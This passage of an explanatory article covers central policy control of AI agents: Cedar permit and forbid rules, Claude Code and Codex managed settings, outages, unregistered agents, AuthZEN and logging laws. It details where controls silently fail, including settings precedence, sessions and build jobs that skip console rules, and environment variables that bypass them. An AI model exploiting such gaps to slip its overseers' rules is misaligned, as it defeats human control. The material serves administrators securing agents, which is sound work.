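| Support agent, $38 | Doesn't apply | Applies | Allow |
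| Support agent, $380 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Deny |
| Returns agent, $380 | Doesn't apply | Applies | Allow |
| Returns agent, $700 | Applies | Applies | Deny |

The returns team cannot change the result in the last row by writing a permit. If the team often has to refund $700 sofas, it must ask the security team to add an exception to the forbid.

These layers protect the company from a team's mistakes, but they don't protect the teams from each other. Cedar takes no account of who wrote a rule and combines them all:

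```
allowed  =  (support permit OR returns permit)
            AND NOT company forbid
```

If the returns team forgets to limit its permit rule to the returns agent, the rule also covers the support agent and raises that agent's refund limit from $100 to $500. A forbid rule with the same omission would block other teams' refunds. Before accepting a team's rules, the retailer should therefore check that they match only that team's agents. A solver can do this by searching for a request from another team's agent that the rules match.

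### Managed settings for coding agents

The retailer's programmers use coding agents, which run commands on their laptops. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes how a company can impose rules on Claude Code that override a developer's own settings. A short policy might block the agent from reading password files and turn off the mode that skips permission prompts.

Developers can still add to the list of commands that Claude Code may run without asking, unless the company sets a lock that makes Claude Code ignore everyone's own permission rules. The lock also discards developers' own prohibitions, so Anthropic advises companies to move any that the company relies on into the managed settings.

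A company can deliver these settings from Anthropic's web console, through device-management software or as a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores the others, apart from a few special settings. If the IT department has put a file with fifty prohibitions on every laptop and somebody then uses the console to set a default model, most or all of the prohibitions stop applying because the console ranks higher. Claude Code shows no warning, although a status command lists the source it skipped. Administrators can avoid this by configuring Claude Code to merge the sources.

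Several teams can also contribute to one policy by putting separate files in a folder. Claude Code reads the files in alphabetical order and combines their lists, but if two files give different values for a single setting, it uses the value from the later file. The security team's file should therefore have a name that sorts last.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of central setting for the company's coding agent, Codex. "Requirements" are limits that users can't override, while "managed defaults" are starting values that users can change during a session. Central rules can forbid a command or make the agent ask first, but they can't allow one. If a central rule and a local rule conflict, the stricter one applies.

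Codex combines its sources setting by setting, so a lower-ranked source can fill in whatever a higher one leaves open. Policies for groups of users work differently. If a developer belongs to both the contractors and the web team, Codex applies only the first matching group's policy. The two products can therefore treat the same pair of rules differently. Suppose one source contains only rule A, and a lower-ranked source contains only rule B, which concerns a different setting:

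| Product | Where the rules come from | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, by default | The console and a file on the laptop | A, and B only if it is one of the special settings |
| Claude Code, with merging on | The console and a file on the laptop | A and B |
| Codex | The central service and a file on the laptop | A and B |
| Codex | Two group policies that both match the user | A |

Both products allow some exceptions. A company can give Codex read-only access on laptops but let it change files on development servers whose names match a pattern, though OpenAI warns that a machine's name doesn't prove which machine it is. For Claude Code, a company can deploy different settings files to different groups. Anthropic's *Managed settings* says that the console can also vary settings by group on the Enterprise plan, but its *Server-managed settings* says that it can't yet.

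### Faster changes and one audit trail

Central rules let a company respond to a new threat without waiting for every team. A new rule at Amazon's gateway takes effect within seconds. Claude Code checks the console for changes at startup and every hour, so if the retailer learns early in the morning that an add-on is stealing passwords, it can block the add-on in most running sessions the same morning. OpenAI states that new requirements for Codex apply immediately, but Codex first looks for an unexpired copy of the requirements on the user's machine, so some users may get the change later.

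Centralising also makes audits easier. If a customer disputes a refund, the retailer can look up the rule that applied that day in one place instead of asking three teams. For Claude Code, the audit log records who changed the central settings, from which device, and the old and new values. Customers also get more consistent treatment, because the French agent can't have a looser gift-card rule than the support agent unless somebody deliberately makes an exception.

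### Outages and bad rules

The central service may be unreachable when an agent starts. Claude Code and Codex handle this in several ways, depending on the company's settings and on whether the machine has a saved copy of the rules:

| Situation | What happens if the agent can't fetch the rules |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, saved copy | It normally starts with the saved copy |
| Claude Code, no saved copy | It normally starts without the central rules, but rules on the device still apply |
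| Claude Code, company requires fresh rules | It doesn't start |
| Codex, valid saved copy | It starts with the saved copy |
| Codex, no valid copy | It starts without the central rules |

Requiring fresh rules closes the gap on new machines, but an outage of Anthropic's service then prevents every developer in the company from starting Claude Code. A less drastic solution is to put the most important prohibitions in a file on each device, where they apply even if the agent has never reached the central service. The retailer could similarly keep a hard limit on refunds in the payment system rather than rely entirely on the gateway.

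A bad rule can do as much damage as an outage. If a company sends out a Claude Code settings file with a missing bracket, the program won't start on any machine that receives the file, even if another source supplies a valid policy. Smaller mistakes do less harm because Claude Code normally skips an invalid rule, shows a warning and applies the rest. For some security settings it uses the strictest value instead, and if it can't read a list of prohibitions at all, it also withholds the permissions listed next to them.

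Companies can limit the damage by first trying a rule on a few machines or in log-only mode. Anthropic recommends checking one machine before the rest, and Codex's group policies let a company start with one team. An urgent rule may have to skip these steps unless the retailer has tested it in advance.

### Slow reviews and missing local knowledge

A central security team may not know that the furniture department refunds a damaged sofa every week, and may take too long to find out. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report based on AWS interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. Some organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and according to the report the policy is then "pushing it underground".

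The main remedy is to centralise less. If the security team writes only the prohibitions, other teams can change their own permit rules within those limits without waiting for a review. The security team still has to handle exceptions, but it should get far fewer requests.

A central policy can also sort projects by risk. At Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, chief data officer Rafael Cavalcanti built a decision tree that classifies projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each of the eight possible combinations has a set risk level and set controls, so a harmless experiment doesn't need the same review as an agent that moves money. The AWS report also advises companies to start new agents with human approval and loosen the controls as the agents prove reliable.

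These interviews show how central review can backfire, but they don't measure how often it does. AWS also sells tools for central control.

### Agents that the rules don't reach

Some teams will run agents outside the system, to avoid a review or because they have never heard of it. Boston University's chief information officer, Chris Sedore, told AWS that 40 to 50 percent of people there use AI at least weekly, some in systems the university provides and some "going rogue". Managed settings don't do much to prevent this. Claude Code's settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't cover a developer who connects another tool to the same model. Anthropic calls the console's settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because users can bypass them on devices their organisation doesn't manage.

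Companies can look for such agents with Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents, which can discover agents on employees' computers. It can also restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee who runs it. But the retailer gets more protection from controlling access to the systems agents need. If the payment system accepts refunds only from the gateway, an unregistered agent can't issue any, even if nobody has discovered it.

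Approved agents can also fall outside the rules. Whether Claude Code receives a company's policy depends on where it runs. Cowork, for instance, is a feature of the Claude desktop app that uses Claude Code but doesn't fetch the console's settings:

| Where Claude Code runs | Rules on the device | Rules from the console |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal on the developer's laptop | Available | Available |
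| A cloud session that Anthropic hosts | Not available | Available |
| Cowork, directly on the laptop | Available | Not available |
| Cowork, in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's servers | Not available | Not available |
| An automated build job with a key from Anthropic's developer console | Available | Not available |

The console's rules don't apply to the build job because its key belongs to a separate organisation in Anthropic's records. Claude Code also skips those rules for a session on a developer's laptop if the developer has set a variable that sends requests to the model through another cloud provider.

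AWS's temporal rules also work only within one account and region, which leaves a gap because companies often give each department its own account. If the support agent passes refunds to a payments agent that Amazon hosts in the finance department's account, the $100 session total no longer covers those refunds. Three of the regions that AWS lists, including Milan, don't support temporal rules. A running total in the payment system avoids these gaps because that system receives every refund, whichever account or vendor the agent uses.

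### AuthZEN, a shared format for requests

A company with agents from several vendors would ideally use one policy engine for all of them, but engines expect requests in different formats. For example, according to Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)*, an enforcement point built for Open Policy Agent won't work with a XACML decision point.

AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has defined a common format. The foundation's members approved version 1.0 as a final standard in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). A request for the kettle refund could look like this:

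```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "identity", "id": "customer-2081" },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "4417" },
  "context":  { "agent": "support-agent", "amount_cents": 3800 }
}
```

The four fields match the principal, action, resource and context that policy engines already use. An enforcement point that sends this request can work with any engine that supports the standard, so the retailer could replace its engine without rebuilding its gateway. The retailer would still have to rewrite its rules, because AuthZEN standardises the request and the answer but not the rule language.

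Somebody also has to turn each MCP tool call into such a request. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, announced two drafts in July that define how to do this. A tool's author can state where each field comes from:

| Field | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Subject | The user's identity in the token |
| Action | The name of the tool |
| Resource | An argument of the call, such as the order number |
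| Agent | The client's identity in the token |

A gateway can then apply the mapping without any code written for that tool. The last row needs care because the support agent and the returns agent may appear under one name if the retailer runs them in the same client. The engine then can't apply their different limits.

A third draft deals with approvals. Cedar can't distinguish "no" from "ask a manager", and other engines each express the difference in their own way. The draft, which the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June, lets an engine answer that it could approve a request once some condition is met. In the foundation's example, an agent tries to pay a vendor more than its limit allows. It receives a reference number for the pending request and can carry on with other work. After a manager approves the payment, the engine evaluates the request again, because the vendor might have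 been blocked in the meantime. The payment goes ahead only if the rules now allow it.

In July the two mapping drafts still needed two rounds of approval before they could become final standards. Olivier argues that companies will also need standards for passing security alerts to the engine and for carrying a decision from one service to the next.

### Fifty million registered agents

*What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents between the service's launch in May and mid-November. Registration gives a company a list of its agents, with their owners and tools, but it doesn't mean that a policy engine checks what the agents do. Once a company connects a platform such as Salesforce or Databricks, Agent 365 adds that platform's agents to the list without any change to their code. An agent registered this way could still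 issue a $380 refund without a policy check.

Microsoft offers controls for registered agents, such as policy templates, limits on which tools and data they can use, and rules that block risky agents or retire inactive ones. For agents on other companies' platforms, many of the controls are still in preview and vary by platform. The count of 50 million agents doesn't show how many are active or have these controls.

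A survey of European businesses by Strand Partners for AWS suggests that many companies are at an earlier stage. More than half of both the smaller and the large businesses used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly, as Markovic reports. Only 10% had a data governance strategy. The survey asked about AI in general rather than agents, and a documented approach falls far short of a rule that software enforces.

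*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own use of central rules in more detail. Its engineers' coding agents must stay inside a sandbox, which limits where they can write files. The agents can reach a list of expected websites, can't reach some others, and need approval for unfamiliar ones. Harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run without approval. When an agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second model reviews the request and approves it if the risk is low or the user has clearly authorised it.

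OpenAI applies central requirements to everyone and tests different settings on particular teams. Its logs record prompts, approvals, tool results and blocked connections. When security software flags unusual activity on a laptop, another AI system uses these logs to work out what the user had asked for and sends its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to measure how often the network rules block or interrupt agents.

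OpenAI doesn't publish those numbers or say how many harmful actions the rules have stopped. The account shows that a large company can run this kind of system every day. But OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in describing the system favourably, and without results it is hard to tell how well the rules work or how much time its engineers lose to them.

### Legal duties to log and oversee agents

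Some companies will soon have to keep records of what their AI systems do, which is easier with a central log. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs and human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk, for example ones that screen job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July. The postponement covers the main requirements for high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new dates, as given in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, are:

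| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Those in listed areas of use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Those built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, so companies don't yet have a full set of standards to follow.

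Colorado has also replaced its AI law before the old one took effect. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers, and it imposes record-keeping duties and penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but that date isn't certain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general has to finish the detailed rules first, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

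The retailer's refund agent probably falls outside Europe's high-risk rules, and a $38 refund is unlikely to count as a consequential decision in Colorado. An agent that helped the retailer choose whom to hire would be more likely to fall under both sets of rules. The policy engine's log would show only that a rule allowed the agent to reject an applicant. The retailer might also have to explain why the agent did so, and a person would have to be able to step in.
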